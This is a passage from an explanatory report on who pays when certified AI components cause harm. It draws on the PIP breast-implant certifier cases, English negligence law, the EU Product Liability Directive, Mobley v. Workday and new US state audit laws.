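A public register of components would help companies replace a faulty part, but it wouldn't compensate people the fault had already harmed. They might claim against the certifier, the component's maker, the finished product's maker or the deployer. Each claim has its own conditions, and some common kinds of harm from AI meet few of them.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

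Europe's best-known litigation over a certifier's liability concerns breast implants made by a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body from 1997 to 2010. It assessed PIP's quality system and design documents, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, so PIP could switch to the approved gel before each one and hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP became insolvent, and thousands of women sued TÜV instead.

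One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law on medical devices required. That court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim compensation from one.

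German courts have been cautious. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected Schmitt's appeal. In 2020 the same court heard a case in which a health insurer sought to recover €50,287 it had spent on operations for 26 women. The court held that TÜV's contract with PIP did not protect the patients, because PIP had signed it to get its product onto the market. But it also held that the law on notified bodies exists partly to protect patients, so they can in principle sue a notified body that breaks it. The lower court had dismissed the claim without deciding whether TÜV had done anything wrong, so the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to Nuremberg.

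French courts went further. In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence appeal court upheld TÜV's liability to 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and they awarded each woman €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). The awards total about €40 million. Three months later, the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

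TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that in May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned part or all of the appeal judgments and sent the matter to Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports the same four rulings as final confirmation of TÜV's liability. Both accounts can be true if the court upheld the finding of fault and overturned other parts of the judgments. The court's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), for example, overturned the Paris judgment only in part. TÜV also points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

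The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a warning sign. The judges in Aix thought the mismatch was obvious, even though it was in purchase records that TÜV had no general duty to read. An auditor of the model maker's filter could face the same question if complaints from blocked fraud victims were in a support inbox that the auditor never asked to see. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require surprise audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't say when an injured person can claim against them.

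Proof was another obstacle. The court in Aix rejected the claims of 6,205 women, almost a third of the total, because their documents didn't show that they had received the implant model TÜV certified. A job applicant could have the same trouble showing which version of a screening tool ranked her, or that one ranked her at all.

### Negligent reports in English and US law

In English law and legal systems based on it, a claim against an assessor depends heavily on whether the claimant lost money or was physically injured.

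The leading case on financial loss is *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company whose audited accounts showed a profit, but alleged that the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care, because the auditor had prepared its report to help shareholders supervise the company, not to guide people buying shares. An auditor generally owes an outsider this duty only if it knows that the outsider, or an identifiable group that includes them, will receive the report for a particular purpose and is likely to rely on it. Without such a limit, an auditor paid a modest fee could owe unlimited sums to people it didn't know would use its report.

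The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). An inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, although its gearbox didn't match its propeller. It crashed, and an injured passenger sued. The court held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, even though they had no contract. The passenger didn't need to have read the certificate, because the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without it.

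Many US states use a test for financial loss similar to the English one. New York is stricter and requires a relationship between the auditor and the claimant that comes close to a contract.

Suppose the bank pays €300,000 to fraud victims whose messages the certified filter had blocked. This is a financial loss, so the bank would have to show that the laboratory knew the model maker would give the certificate to banks choosing a filter. The laboratory would probably reply that the certificate covered only the requests it had tested. A buyer of a service with a SOC 2 report is in a somewhat better position, because these reports usually list existing and prospective customers as permitted readers. A rejected job applicant is in a worse position, because she has lost income rather than been injured, and has probably never seen a certificate.

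### The EU Product Liability Directive

A person injured by a defective product in the EU can often claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

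The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a defective component made the finished product defective, she can claim the full amount from either maker. If the insulin app from the earlier example recommended a dangerous dose because its filter failed, the patient could sue the app's maker, the filter's maker or both. Whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other. The Directive does not make certifiers liable.

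The component's maker has a defence if the fault came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. Clear assumptions of use would help to establish that defence. If the filter's maker had written that the app must hold every dose until the filter returns a result, and the app released one early, the fault would be in the app's design.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product, and can't recover anything under the Directive from the volunteers who wrote the faulty part. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away model weights. If it does so to attract customers to its paid services, a court might well treat this as commercial activity.

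If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes it is defective. If the product meets every rule, the court takes this into account but can still find it defective. Compliance is a full defence only if the law required the feature that caused the harm. A valid certificate is therefore useful evidence but doesn't rule out liability. The court can also order a company to disclose evidence, which could include an unfavourable audit report.

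Many harms from AI fall outside the Directive because it covers only some kinds of damage.

| What happens | Can the person claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A dosing app's filter fails and a patient is injured | Yes |
| A companion app's filter fails and a teenager develops depression | Yes, if the harm to mental health is medically recognised |
| A faulty AI library destroys a family's photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
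| The bank's filter blocks a report of fraud and the customer loses €4,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The screening tool ranks a qualified applicant low because of her age | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

In the last two cases the person would have to use other laws, such as those on payments or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

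### The product maker's own duty

A supplier's certificate rarely ends the duties of the company that uses the component. When liability doesn't depend on negligence, as under the Directive, it doesn't matter how carefully the product maker chose its supplier. When negligence does matter, a certificate helps show that the company took reasonable care, but only for the risk the assessor examined. The bank could cite the filter's certificate if a customer complained about abusive text in English, but the certificate would be little help if the complaint was that the bank had never tested messages about stolen cards.

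Deployers also answer for what they tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A certificate for the chatbot's underlying model would not obviously have changed that finding, because the error concerned Air Canada's own policy.

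Under US employment law, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended this. One defence is that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, but a certificate for the vendor's management system does not show either.

A product maker can ask its supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses, but the contract may cap the amount. If the screening firm owes rejected applicants $2 million and its contract caps the model maker's liability at a year's fees of $150,000, the firm bears the remaining $1.85 million.

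### *Mobley v. Workday*

Applicants can also sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has decided whether it did.

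Workday first argued that federal law on job discrimination applies to employers, and that it was not the one hiring. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it didn't find candidates for employers. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge was partly trying to avoid loopholes in liability. If employers could hand their screening to a vendor that the law didn't cover, applicants might have nobody to sue over the tool's design.

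In May 2025 the judge allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. She accepted for the time being that using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was a single policy affecting all of them (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age law lets only employees, not applicants, challenge a practice for its unequal effects (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a lawyer's account). In June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

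The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

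Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would be rejected or ignored with or without the AI. BIN 1230 reports that, by the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Detecting unfair screening would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

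Workday's argument that each employer uses its tool differently could help it in court, but it also weakens the case for relying on a shared approval. If a tool's effects depend so much on each employer's settings and decisions that a court has to judge them job by job, the vendor's certificate can't show that a particular employer uses the tool fairly. If the effects are much the same everywhere, one audit is more useful, but one fault can lead to a very large claim.

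### What Workday's attestations cover

In June 2025, a month after the judge allowed the group age claim, Workday (2025) announced two independent assessments of its AI work. Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai runs, had certified the company to ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, had assessed it against NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Workday says both looked at its governance programme, including its fairness testing and its security and privacy controls.

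The lawsuit, by contrast, is about how the tool treats applicants. A finding of discrimination would not prove that Schellman or Coalfire had made a mistake, because neither announced any result about how applicants of different ages fared. Workday also had neither document for most of the six years of applications that the proposed classes cover.

It is also unclear whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers all the disputed features. Two of them, Spotlight and Fetch, come from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024. Workday's compliance page lists HiredScore under its SOC 2 report and its main security certificate, but not under ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO/IEC 42001 list includes broad products such as "Human Capital Management", which the certificate itself may define more exactly. An employer that uses HiredScore should ask Workday whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers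 it.

### State audit laws and legal protection

US states have begun to regulate audits of AI. California dropped a proposed requirement for annual audits from SB 53 before the bill became law in 2025, but three states went further in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication |
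| California (SB 813) | Sets up working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California (AB 1405) | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Orders a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

None of these provisions gives a company that passes an audit protection from lawsuits. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model.

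Texas comes closer, though its AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require an outside audit. Under that law, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's framework or a similar one. An assessment like Coalfire's could help a company prove that it qualifies by the second route. But the defence applies only to claims the state's attorney general brings under that law, so it would not help against a private lawsuit like Mobley's.

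Supporters of legal protection argue that without it, companies have a reason not to look for faults. An audit creates a written record of problems that a plaintiff may later obtain, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one. Protection would make the audit a legal advantage instead of a risk. It might also make small developers easier to insure.

The objection to legal protection is that it rewards a company for passing an audit, and the easiest way to pass is to choose a lenient auditor. Suppose 100 developers each have a model with the same serious fault. A strict auditor would miss it in 10 of the models and a lenient one in 60. If every developer chooses the lenient auditor, 60 faulty models get legal protection instead of 10, and the developers probably pay less for the audits. A buyer can't easily tell from a finished report how carefully anyone did the work, as the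 allegations about Delve show. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because Andersen had as much of it to lose as almost any firm and still approved the accounts. Legislators could reduce the problem by having the regulator choose the auditor, by limiting the audited company's legal protection to the harms the auditor tested for, and by removing that protection if the company withheld evidence. They would also need to decide who pays the injured person. In the PIP case the manufacturer had no money, so patients depended on the certifier for compensation. A law that protected an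 audited company and left its auditor with no duty to outsiders could leave injured people uncompensated even when the company could pay.

Protection for a model's developer would not automatically extend to companies that build on the model, and there is good reason not to extend it. The Illinois audits mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and do not assess the screening firm's rankings. The firm may also have fine-tuned the model since the audit. But protecting only the developer could leave the firm worse off than protecting no one. Suppose a court finds that an applicant lost $100,000 and that the model was 70% to blame and the firm's design 30%. If the developer is immune, the firm may have to pay the whole amount, or the applicant may recover only $30,000, depending on how the state divides liability.
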